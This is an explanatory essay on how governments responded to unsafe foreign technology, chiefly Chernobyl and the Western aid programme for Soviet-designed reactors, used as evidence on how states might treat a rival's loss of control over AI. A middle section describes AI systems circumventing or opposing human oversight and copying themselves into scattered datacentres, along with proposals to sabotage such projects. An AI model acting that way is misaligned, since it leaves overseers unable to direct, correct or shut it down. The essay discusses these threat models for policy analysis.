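# How states have responded to unsafe foreign reactors and laboratories, and what this suggests about a rival's uncontrolled AI

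## Fear of accident and fear of intent

States usually fear a foreign technology because of what its owner might do with it, but sometimes they fear that it will fail. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Nobody thought the Soviet government had meant to harm its neighbours, yet Western governments spent many of the following years trying to repair or close other Soviet-designed reactors. Foreign laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens have caused similar worry, since an outbreak that begins with a leak can cross any border. Governments have responded to these dangers mainly with money, engineers and diplomatic pressure.

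Some strategists expect that a state would sabotage or even bomb a rival's AI project if it saw the rival losing control of a powerful system. Past responses to unsafe foreign reactors and laboratories offer some evidence on this, because they show how governments behave when a foreign technology endangers them without anyone abroad intending harm.

Here, the operating state is the state on whose territory the reactor, laboratory or AI project runs, and an exposed state is any other state that an accident there would harm. An exposed state may be the operating state's enemy, its ally, or a neighbour with no quarrel with it, and one reactor can have a dozen exposed states. The operating state's own people live closest to the danger.

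### Two reasons to fear a rival's technology

A government that fears intent expects the owner to choose to use the technology against it, so it studies the owner's aims, alliances and past conduct. When the fear is of an accident caused by faulty equipment or the people who look after it, it is more useful to ask about design, maintenance, training and money, and whether the operators would admit to a fault in time.

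Deterrence can do less to prevent an accident than an attack. A government that is planning an attack can drop the plan if it expects retaliation to be too damaging. A government whose reactor is overheating already badly wants to stop it, and a threat of retaliation does not help it do so. Threats can still influence earlier choices, such as whether to run a reactor of doubtful safety in the first place.

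Writers on AI make much the same distinction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that their field usually divided risks into misuse and accident. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious. Accidents involve systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, still uses a similar division, with separate headings for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

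Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division between accident and intent too narrow, because it covers only the last step before the harm. Their example is an accident that competition made more likely, in which a car Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the future of Uber's self-driving unit was in doubt.

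Governments can make the same trade on a larger scale. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race might accept a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before which some physicists feared that the weapon might accidentally ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the largest acceptable chance at three in a million, and calculations put the real chance lower. An operating state that knowingly runs a large risk of that kind intends no harm to its neighbours, but its lack of intent may not reassure them much.

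Laboratories also make it hard to separate fear of accident from fear of intent. An institute that grows anthrax may be making vaccines or weapons, and the two can look much alike from abroad. Foreign governments have sometimes held both fears about the same laboratory, or moved from one to the other as evidence came in.

### Pre-emptive and preventive strikes

A preventive strike aims to remove a danger that the attacker expects later but that is not yet imminent, while a pre-emptive strike answers an enemy who is about to attack. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, distinguishes the two by motive. The pre-emptor would rather strike first than second, while the preventer would rather fight sooner than later, usually because the military balance is shifting in the enemy's favor. The study treats Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the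 standard case of pre-emption, and arguably the only clear one in a century. It considers Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, a classic preventive attack.

Gray's *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) adds a third category, precautionary war, in which the attacker merely suspects that a threat might emerge one day. According to RAND, international law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one. Gray, who defends prevention as an occasional necessity, disagrees. He reads the right of self-defence broadly enough to make preventive action "legal enough", and concedes that this leaves the law with little power to restrain anyone.

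All of these definitions presuppose an enemy. The RAND study groups pre-emption and prevention together as responses to an adversary who will commit armed aggression, or is unacceptably likely to. An air raid on a badly run foreign power station solely to prevent a meltdown would fit neither category. Gray's wording is looser because it also covers action against a predicted enemy who would otherwise behave intolerably, which might include gross recklessness. Strategists probably left this gap because they had few such raids, if any, to classify. The question about AI requires the wider sense of preventive strike, in which the danger may be of any kind.

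RAND's test for when a first strike becomes attractive also applies to accidents. The test depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much better off the striker would be by moving first. For an accident, the corresponding factors are the chance of failure and the harm a strike would avert, minus the harm the strike itself would do.

### From notification to strike

An exposed state's possible responses can be roughly ranked by how far they override the operating state's wishes. The mildest is notification, in which the operating state warns others of a hazardous activity or an emergency so that they can prepare. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, tried to codify such duties in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The preamble affirms each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources,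 but adds that a state's freedom to carry on activities in its territory "is not unlimited". The draft has articles on preparing for emergencies, notifying other states of them and settling disputes. It came out of broader work, begun in 1978, on liability for the harmful consequences of acts that international law does not prohibit. Running a reactor is such an act, so an exposed state often cannot simply accuse the operating state of breaking the law.

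Under technical aid programmes, foreign engineers inspect the plant, and foreign governments pay for fire doors, control systems or training. The operating state has to let the engineers in, but it gets equipment or training it wants. Conditional aid offers money, or a larger reward such as membership of the European Union, in return for a specific policy step, for example setting a date for closing a reactor. Political scientists call this conditionality. The operating state can still refuse, but it then loses what was offered.

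With legal and economic pressure, the exposed state moves from making offers to imposing measures. It may file a complaint with a treaty body, refuse to buy a plant's electricity, or restrict trade and finance. These measures are public, and the plant keeps running unless its owner gives way.

Sabotage and strikes do not depend on the owner's decision. Sabotage damages the project from within or over a network, usually in secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists several precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapon work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. A strike damages the project openly, with bombs or missiles, as at Osirak. The Osirak raid and all the listed operations targeted suspected or actual weapons programmes.

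States can take several of these steps at once. An exposed state may pay for repairs through one ministry while threatening a lawsuit through another. The order is still useful for comparing cases, because it shows how far a government was prepared to go and which more forceful options it did not use.

### Loss of control and the question about AI

Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), depends on whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared many such definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no common one. Some writers reserve the term for systems more intelligent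 than humans, and writers also disagree about whether people could ever recover control. The second disagreement matters a good deal to an exposed state, which has a reason to help the operating state contain the incident if recovery is possible but can only usefully act beforehand if it is not.

An AI can also become uncontrolled in several ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, and active loss of control, where systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual surrender of decisions to automation, a deliberate release by someone who wants to do damage, and an accident in which automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards. The accident most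 resembles a reactor explosion. Gradual surrender gives a foreign government no obvious moment to respond, and a deliberate release involves intent, though possibly that of one person rather than the operating state.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the plainest argument that a state's loss of control over its AI could lead others to attack. A rival with a vastly more capable AI could dominate every other state if it kept control, and would endanger them all, as well as itself, if it lost control. Since survival is at stake either way, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will act to disable such a project, and they base a scheme of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on this expectation. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects human extinction to follow from superintelligent AI by default, also write that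 either fear could motivate sabotage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, though they give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask whether states would fight to gain or deny that advantage. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a new kind of danger, without the same record in past arms races. It therefore remains unclear whether a state that feared only a rival's loss of control, and not its domination, would resort to sabotage or attack.

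### Why these cases

Two groups of cases bear directly on that question, because the states involved mainly feared an accident. The first is the Soviet-designed power reactors. Western donors worried most about two high-risk types, the RBMK, the graphite-moderated, water-cooled reactor used at Chernobyl, and the VVER-440/230, the oldest Soviet type of pressurised-water power reactor. They judged that neither was worth the cost of upgrading and wanted both closed. The states operating these reactors ranged from a nuclear superpower to small countries that hoped to join the European Union, so very different governments came under pressure over similar reactors.

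The second group of cases is foreign high-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3 or 4, the top two of four levels. They resemble AI projects in ways that reactors do not. Outsiders find it hard to tell what goes on inside them, the same work can serve medicine or weapons, and a pathogen that escapes can multiply. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an AI could also multiply, by copying itself into scattered datacentres.

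The contrast group consists of nuclear sites that other states attacked, Osirak among them. The technology is close to that of the first family, but the attackers feared a bomb. The comparison is rough, because Iraq in 1981 had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, while the Soviet Union in 1986 had thousands. That difference alone might explain why states bombed one reactor and sent engineers to the others. The contrast group also includes only sites that were attacked, so it cannot show that fear of intent generally leads to an attack. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and the RAND paper notes how differently it later treated the programmes of Iraq and North Korea.

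Secrecy may also make aid look more dominant than it was. Saboteurs do not publish accounts as repair funds do, and Barnett and Scher suspect that much of the record of international sabotage is still classified.

A handful of cases can show what officials feared, which options they discussed and what put them off the harsher ones, but not how often fear of an accident leads to a strike. Even twenty independent cases without a strike would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. The real cases are also far from independent, since the same few donors dealt with many of the same reactors in the same decade.

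## Chernobyl and the first international response, 1986–1991

Chernobyl made foreign governments afraid of Soviet reactors, and much of the danger lay in the design of the RBMK. Reactors of this general kind need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium atoms more readily, and a coolant, which carries off the heat. In most Western power reactors ordinary water does both jobs, so the chain reaction fades if the water boils away. An RBMK uses graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant, and the water also absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing them, so the reaction speeds up and makes more heat and more steam. Engineers call this feedback a positive void coefficient, after the steam bubbles, or voids, in the water.

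According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, losing all cooling water would have lowered an RBMK's reactivity by about 2β with fresh fuel, but raised it by 4β to 5β with the partly burnt fuel of normal operation. β is the share of neutrons, under one per cent, that emerge late, many of them by several seconds. Operators can control a reactor only because its chain reaction depends on these late neutrons. Once reactivity exceeds 1β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply many times within a second. The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative. It became positive because the RBMK's designers let operators remove fixed neutron absorbers as the fuel aged, to get more energy out of each load.

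### How the reactor ran away

At normal power, uranium fuel absorbed more neutrons as it heated up, which counteracted the positive void coefficient. At low power this effect could be too weak, because the volume of steam grows fastest when there is little steam to begin with, and so a small rise in heat had a large effect. A reactor that has recently cut its power also accumulates xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons, so operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reaction going. Removing the rods made the void coefficient still more positive. Below a tenth of full power, the automatic controls relied on detectors outside the core, which could not show where the reaction was concentrated in a core seven metres high and nearly twelve across.

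The emergency rods also had a fault. Each carried a length of graphite below its absorbing section, to keep water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the rod. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. The rod took 18 seconds to insert fully. As it started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it and raised the reactivity in the bottom of the core for a few seconds. Engineers call this a positive scram, where "scram" means an emergency shutdown.

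The RBMK also lacked a single strong building around the whole reactor, which most Western plants had. Separate compartments enclosed parts of the cooling circuit, and the compartment around the core could withstand the bursting of about two of its more than 1,600 pressure tubes. If many burst together, the steam would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear the remaining tubes apart.

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine, spinning down after a power cut, could briefly drive the cooling pumps. They ran the reactor at half power for about eleven hours with the emergency core cooling switched off, which the chief engineer had authorised. At 00:28 on 26 April the reactor's thermal power collapsed to 30 megawatts, about one per cent of full power, for reasons that remain unclear. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods but could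 raise the power only to 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test, although the plan called for 700. With all eight main pumps running, the water entering the core was already close to boiling. Steam to the turbine was shut off at 01:23:04, and as four of the pumps slowed, more of the water boiled.

An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a runaway rise in power, according to the timeline in *Nuclear Engineering International*. The log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped partway into the core. Nobody knows for certain what began the surge, but the IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive.

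Soviet engineers had seen the rod fault in 1983 at the Ignalina RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes that he never made, apparently because most of the people involved thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at a Leningrad RBMK in 1975 had already shown the reactor's instability, but the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused that accident. Until 1984 the safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

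### How other countries found out

On the morning of Monday 28 April, two days after the explosion, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark power station sounded as workers passed through. The managers suspected their own reactors and evacuated most of the staff. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, describes how scientists then traced the source within hours. Defence researchers ran a network of air filters built to detect nuclear tests, and the mixture of radioactive substances on a Stockholm filter showed that they came from a reactor. Weather records indicated that the air had come from over the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

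Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident, and the officials denied it. The embassy asked again that afternoon and got no confirmation, according to the *Kyiv Post*. At nine in the evening, a Moscow newsreader read four sentences acknowledging that an accident had damaged a reactor, *Time* reported. The broadcast came nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

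The Soviet government stayed silent partly because its leaders were misinformed. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that the first official report to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, described the fire as out, the core as being cooled and evacuation as unnecessary. The leaders soon learned that this was wrong and ordered the evacuation of the nearby town of Pripyat, but they still told foreign governments nothing. On 28 April, the day Sweden began asking questions, the Politburo agreed to prepare a press announcement, so it is hard to tell how much those questions influenced the decision.

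Fallout landed mostly where it rained as the cloud passed. Around Gävle and Sundsvall, the worst-hit parts of Sweden, caesium on the ground was more than a hundred times the average left by all past weapons tests, while the far north received very little. Farmers in affected areas kept cows indoors so that radioactive iodine would not reach the milk. The lasting damage fell on the Sami, who lived mainly by herding reindeer, because reindeer eat lichen that holds caesium. Many reindeer from the worst areas measured above 10,000 becquerels per kilogram, when the limit for sale was 300. The Swedish institute's very tentative estimate of the total dose to the population was 10,000 person-sieverts. At the five per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert that radiation protection experts now commonly assume, that would mean about 500 deaths over several decades, too few to detect in a country of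 eight million.

The Soviet Union, which operated the reactor, suffered far more than other states. By August, Soviet officials had counted 31 deaths, 203 cases of acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuees, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

### Help offered and help accepted

The United States offered technical and medical help at once, and West Germany's interior minister offered whatever expertise and equipment Moscow needed. On 30 April, a Soviet diplomat delivered a note thanking the United States but declining its help for the present. But *Time* reported that on the morning of 29 April a Soviet science officer had gone unannounced to the West German nuclear industry's association in Bonn to ask who could advise on putting out a graphite fire. Swedish officials received a similar request the same day.

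The Soviet government accepted help from Robert Gale, a bone-marrow specialist from Los Angeles, within two days of his offer. Gale had made the offer through Armand Hammer, an American businessman with long-standing Soviet connections, and did not want to look like an envoy of the US government. His transplants drew enormous press attention, but Soviet doctors judged them appropriate for only 13 of the 203 radiation patients, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Soviets Disparage Transplants for Chernobyl Victims*. Soviet officials seem to have found it easier to take help from private people and trade bodies than from a rival government.

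The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, were meeting in Tokyo that week. Their statement of 5 May renewed the offer of help "as and when requested" and criticised Moscow for failing to inform others (Reagan Library, 1986). It also said that each country was fully responsible for the safety of its own reactors, and called for a treaty on reporting accidents. It did not ask the Soviet Union to close any reactors. Reports were circulating that West Germany wanted reactors like Chernobyl's shut. In case journalists asked about this, American officials had prepared to say that they had seen no official report and knew too little to comment (Reagan Library, *Nuclear Accident* file).

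One reason for this restraint was that the exposed states had reactors too. *The Japan Times* (2017) found from declassified records that Japan, the summit's host, had references to "radiation" and "concerns" about the accident removed from the draft. Japan also worked to keep the group supportive of nuclear power. Another reason was arms control. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, advised against exploiting the disaster too heavily because doing so might alienate European opinion and corner the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in later negotiations. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said publicly that a country is obliged to inform others when an accident crosses its borders, but he was inclined to give Moscow the benefit of the doubt while it dealt with the disaster.

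### The Vienna meeting and the two conventions

In August 1986 Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov presented an account of the accident to experts at the IAEA in Vienna. They described the runaway in detail and conceded that the positive void coefficient had played a part. They attributed the accident mainly to a highly improbable series of operator violations and left out the rod fault, although Soviet investigators had identified defects in the design by early June. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and largely adopted it.

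Western analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data. Some could not do so with the void effect alone and proposed another mechanism, the positive scram, which Soviet experts acknowledged at a conference in 1987. A Soviet commission set up in 1990 listed breaches of the country's own safety rules in the design, and in 1992 the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor. Outsiders could therefore correct the Soviet account, but only because Moscow had given them data, and they took a year to find a central fault that Soviet engineers had known about since 1983.

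The treaty that the G7 wanted came quickly. The British energy secretary told the UK Parliament (1986) that the IAEA's board had commissioned a draft on 21 May. Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers accidents whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state. The operating state must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, when and where. It must promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the composition of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

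The 1986 Early Notification Convention does not define "radiological safety significance", so the operating state decides for itself whether it must notify others. It has to share only the data it has at the time. Under these rules, Moscow could have stayed silent in good faith for the first hours of 26 April, because it had reports that the reactor was undamaged, but not for the next two days. The list of covered facilities does not mention nuclear weapons, and notice of other accidents is voluntary. When they join, states may also opt out of binding dispute settlement. Above all, the duty begins only once an accident has happened, so a neighbour gains no right to examine a reactor beforehand.

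The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) leaves even more to consent. A state in trouble may ask for help, and any state it asks must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but may refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, normally gives the foreign helpers legal immunity, and bears most claims for damage they cause. These provisions remove practical reasons for refusing to send a team, but a government may still choose to cope alone, as Moscow did in 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to the notification convention and 131 to the assistance convention.

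Plant operators founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Its members exchange incident reports and send teams to review one another's plants. Until then, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Nuclear Safety and International Governance*, plants had tended to run in isolation, without pooling their operating data. The association keeps its reviews confidential, which probably makes operators franker with one another but gives governments at risk from foreign reactors little they can use to press for repairs.

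### Repairs without outsiders

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union modified its remaining RBMKs itself. Engineers added up to 90 absorbers to each core and raised the fuel's enrichment to compensate, which reduced the void coefficient. They replaced the faulty control rods and cut insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a fast shutdown system with 24 more rods, which could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Its designers estimated that this was enough to cover a complete loss of coolant in the modified core. Operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection and were no longer allowed to run the reactors steadily below 700 megawatts.

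These changes dealt directly with the causes of the 1986 accident, and they may have done more to prevent a repeat than anything foreign governments did in those years. But the IAEA's advisers could say only that they "had been told" of most of them. The advisers also warned that part of the benefit would be lost if operators used the richer fuel to run each load longer. The changes did not give the reactors a full containment.

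### Access after 1989

*The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) dates Western governments' first chance at a direct role to the collapse of communism. Before that they had little to bargain with, because the Soviet government was not asking for money to repair its reactors. The IAEA's safety standards were voluntary. Moscow had approved them all, but they were written for plants with containment buildings, which Soviet plants often lacked. Published descriptions of the RBMK, which descended from reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons, were incomplete. When a rumour of another Soviet accident spread through Europe in February 1988, the White House could say only that it had "no indication" of one, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident*.

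As communist governments fell, their successors began asking for inspections. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* describes the IAEA's review of the VVER-440/230, the other high-risk reactor type, which began in September 1990. The reactor's emergency cooling could not cope with a break in a large pipe, and the compartments meant to hold in radioactive steam leaked badly. Years of neutron bombardment had made the steel in the reactor vessels brittle.

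Inspectors found worse conditions at Kozloduy in Bulgaria, which had four of these reactors. In November 1990 they reported a general absence of safety culture and too small a safety margin against earthquakes. When a team returned in June 1991, it found poor radiation protection, incomplete operating procedures and no structured training for operators. The end of Soviet control had let the inspectors in, but it had also made the plant more dangerous. Conditions had deteriorated that spring after Russian technicians left in a dispute over pay.

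The IAEA could not order a closure, but it told the Bulgarian government that it was imprudent to keep running the reactors in that condition. Bulgaria agreed somewhat reluctantly, and by November 1991 it had shut Units 1 and 2 for repairs, some months before the G7 drew up its 1992 aid programme.

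## The Western safety programme for Soviet-designed reactors

The inspectors at Kozloduy could tell Bulgaria what was wrong with its reactors, but Bulgaria and the other states running Soviet-designed reactors lacked the money for repairs. The collapse of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991 made repairs harder still. Most of the people who understood the reactors' design worked in Russia, while many of the reactors were now in independent Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia. Plants took spare parts from half-built reactors, and customers seldom paid for electricity in cash. In Ukraine the average nuclear safety inspector earned $40 to $80 a month, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress.

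### The agencies and the funds

The American programme began in 1992 as the Lisbon Initiative on Multilateral Nuclear Safety. It aimed to make accidents less likely and to get the high-risk reactors closed. The Department of Energy worked with the plants, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, trained and equipped foreign regulators. GAO's audit *Nuclear Safety* (1996) reports that the Department of Energy at first expected to spend between $25 million and $40 million, and perhaps another $100 million later. By 2000 the department was projecting $709 million.

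At their Munich summit in July 1992, the G7 leaders agreed on a joint programme to improve training and procedures, make quick technical repairs and strengthen regulators. For later years, they proposed studying whether other energy sources could replace the high-risk reactors and whether newer Soviet designs were worth upgrading. They wanted the high-risk reactors closed as soon as practicable, but they set no dates and did not make the aid depend on closure.

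In 1993 the G7 created the Nuclear Safety Account to fill gaps left by separate agreements between individual donors and operating states. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a new bank for investing in formerly communist countries, managed the account and paid out its money as grants. The EBRD lists Russia and Ukraine, two of the states whose reactors had caused concern, among the contributors. Unlike the Munich programme, the account attached conditions to its grants. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Ukraine agreed to close high-risk reactors once certain requirements had been met, such as finding replacement energy. Russia's agreement centred on new procedures for licensing its reactors.

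The European Union gave more than any other donor. Its PHARE programme covered Central and Eastern Europe, and TACIS (Technical Assistance for the Commonwealth of Independent States) covered Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Armenia. Through 1998, TACIS received over three-quarters of the Union's money for reactor safety. Because many donors had projects at the same plants, a centre in Brussels kept a shared database of who was paying for what.

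The European Commission had also begun to examine the RBMK itself. In 1991 it brought together experts from eight Western countries and from Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania, the three states that ran RBMKs. The group studied the design jointly with its operators, whereas the IAEA's advisers had relied on Soviet accounts. It covered the physics of the core, the control systems, the operators' behaviour and their dealings with regulators. According to the European Commission's *Expert Review of RBMK Consortium Report*, the group finished in March 1994 with more than 300 recommendations. Designers and operators had already recognised many of the problems and acted on them, but some of the important recommendations were new. The group based its work on Smolensk 3 in Russia and Ignalina 2 in Lithuania, both of the latest generation, and older RBMKs probably had more faults.

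### Cheap repairs, then closure

Donors sorted the reactors into two groups. Van Oudenaren describes the plan for the RBMKs and VVER-440/230s as short-term, fairly cheap improvements followed by closure as soon as practical. The newer pressurised-water types, the VVER-440/213 and VVER-1000, would get larger, more fundamental upgrades. Many of the newer reactors were still under construction and, once complete, could replace some of the power lost when the older ones closed.

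The donors were willing to give money for fire doors and training but could not afford to finish whole power stations. They were also urging the operating states to charge customers the full cost of electricity, and a large construction subsidy would have undercut that advice. The big upgrades therefore depended on loans, and in June 1993 the European Union opened a credit line of 1.1 billion ECU, the forerunner of the euro, for them. Lenders had to believe that a plant would earn enough to repay them, which was hard to judge in countries where nobody could forecast electricity demand or prices.

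The plan also had opponents in both the West and the East. Western critics of nuclear power objected to finishing any reactors in the East, but leaving them unfinished would have removed the main reward for closing the old ones. Many in the operating states' nuclear industries wanted the new reactors but meant to keep the old ones too.

A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions found that it was technically possible to shut all the high-risk reactors and replace them by the mid to late 1990s. GAO gives the cost as about $21 billion. Cochran and Bowling, in *The Role of the G-7 in Shutting Down Dangerous Soviet-Designed Reactors*, put the fastest phase-out at about $18 billion, against $24 billion or $25 billion for plans that upgraded existing reactors and finished new ones. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted the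 reactors closed. Even the fastest phase-out still needed funding. The G7 had assumed that the operating states would become market economies and attract investors. When that happened slowly or not at all, a World Bank official told GAO that the real cost would be much higher than the study's estimate.

### What $1.9 billion bought

By November 1999, the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion, less than a tenth of the $21 billion. The United States gave $545 million and the European Union $753 million. Russia was due to receive $734 million and Ukraine $629 million, together about 71 per cent of the total. Donors put $737 million into improving plant operation, for instance through training, $492 million into quick technical repairs and $274 million into regulators. Only $83 million went to long-term upgrades of newer reactors,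 the part of the plan that relied on loans.

Some of the most useful purchases were full-scope training simulators, which copy a reactor's control room so that operators can practise emergencies safely. In 1998 the United States gave one to the Khmelnytskyy plant in Ukraine, where staff had until then learned entirely from books. A plant official told GAO that the training had since helped operators to handle a real incident correctly and avoid a shutdown that would have cost $600,000 in lost sales. The United States also helped plants to write new emergency instructions, under which operators respond to instrument readings and can stabilise the reactor before they know what went wrong.

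Fire was a serious danger at Soviet nuclear plants, which had more than a hundred fires between 1980 and 1988 and many wooden doors. The Department of Energy fitted metal doors, smoke detectors and fireproofing at a few plants, hoping other plants would do the same. Ukrainian officials said their plants needed about 2,000 more doors, but the local company that made them had stopped because the plants could not pay. By September 1999 the United States had spent about $15 million on fire safety and $54 million on managing the programme.

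Free equipment could be hard to deliver. Russian customs officers impounded 100 American fire suits bound for the Smolensk plant because nobody had paid duty on them, although a treaty made them duty-free. A court gave the suits to a local fire company, which had no use for them and passed them on to the plant about a year after they reached Russia. Legal liability also caused delays. In 1994 the contractor that ran the American laboratory in charge of the programme refused some of the work because it could have faced ruinous claims if a reactor it had worked on later failed. The Department of Energy had to move the programme to another laboratory.

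Fear of hostile intent also interrupted the work. In January 1999 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian institute that had designed the RBMK, after finding that it had given Iran sensitive help with missiles or nuclear technology. The Department of Energy suspended about $2 million of safety contracts with the institute, and the safety assessment of a reactor at Kursk stalled. The American government had been treating the institute's engineers both as partners in preventing an accident and as suppliers to a hostile weapons programme, and it put the weapons concern first when the two conflicted.

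### Safer by an unknown amount

Experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in Vienna in June 1999 to judge the results. They agreed that regulators had become stronger and that operators were running the plants better. Progress varied widely between countries, and American representatives thought that only Hungary, the Czech Republic and to some extent Slovakia had really adopted Western safety practices. They ranked Russia last.

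Nobody could say how much less likely an accident had become, because the plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data and there was no earlier baseline. The Department of Energy instead counted what it had supplied, such as training for more than 6,000 operators. Some operating states offered calculated accident probabilities as proof that their reactors were now safe. American specialists objected that the results can vary widely with the data, software and depth of analysis. They found the calculations useful for exposing weak points in a plant, but warned that the final figure was easy to manipulate.

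In March 1996, the French and German nuclear safety agencies thought that improvements had reduced the risk of another accident like Chernobyl, but that the risk of a serious accident was still too great. In a separate study, the German agency called a repeat of Chernobyl "virtually impossible", though it still found many faults in the RBMKs. Much of the improvement came from the Soviet Union's own repairs, which were made before most of the aid arrived. Cochran and Bowling compared the aid to a Band-Aid on a compound fracture, and suspected that donors had designed some projects mainly to give work to Western nuclear companies that were short of money.

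In 1996 the donors counted 26 high-risk reactors in operation, and by April 2000 there were still 25. Ukraine had shut one at Chernobyl because it could not afford to replace worn-out parts, while Armenia had put an old reactor back into service. Germany, by contrast, closed its high-risk reactors quickly. Unification in 1990 made it responsible for four VVER-440/230s in the former East Germany, and it shut them all. It did not have to persuade anyone else, and it could afford the cost.

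Officials from several donor countries told GAO that quick closure elsewhere had never been realistic. In 1997 nuclear power supplied 83 per cent of Lithuania's electricity, 47 per cent of Ukraine's and 14 per cent of Russia's. Plants also heated nearby homes, and each employed several thousand people with few other job prospects. These facts explain Lithuania's reluctance to close its reactors better than Russia's. Cochran and Bowling pointed out that Russian electricity use fell by a fifth between 1990 and 1994, when the country's most dangerous plants produced only about 6 per cent of its power. Russia could probably have done without that electricity, but the reactors produced it cheaply, and the people who ran them saw no technical reason to stop.

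### How repairs prolonged operation

Making an old reactor safer also tends to make it more useful to its owner. Training on the Khmelnytskyy simulator prevented a costly shutdown, and the same training at an RBMK would help that plant earn money too. Van Oudenaren notes that Western grants led operating states to spend their own money on the same plants, and that these states then wanted years of operation in return.

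The United States tried to pay for safety improvements without extending the reactors' lives, so it refused to supply large components, major piping or wiring. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted in 1993 that it was hard to separate short-term safety improvements from upgrades that would encourage long-term operation. The Department of Energy set aside about $8.5 million to teach RBMK staff Western maintenance methods and give them equipment such as lathes for preparing large pipes for welding. The department maintained that this would not prolong the reactors' lives, but GAO disagreed in part, because repairing or replacing any part that a plant depends on helps to keep it running.

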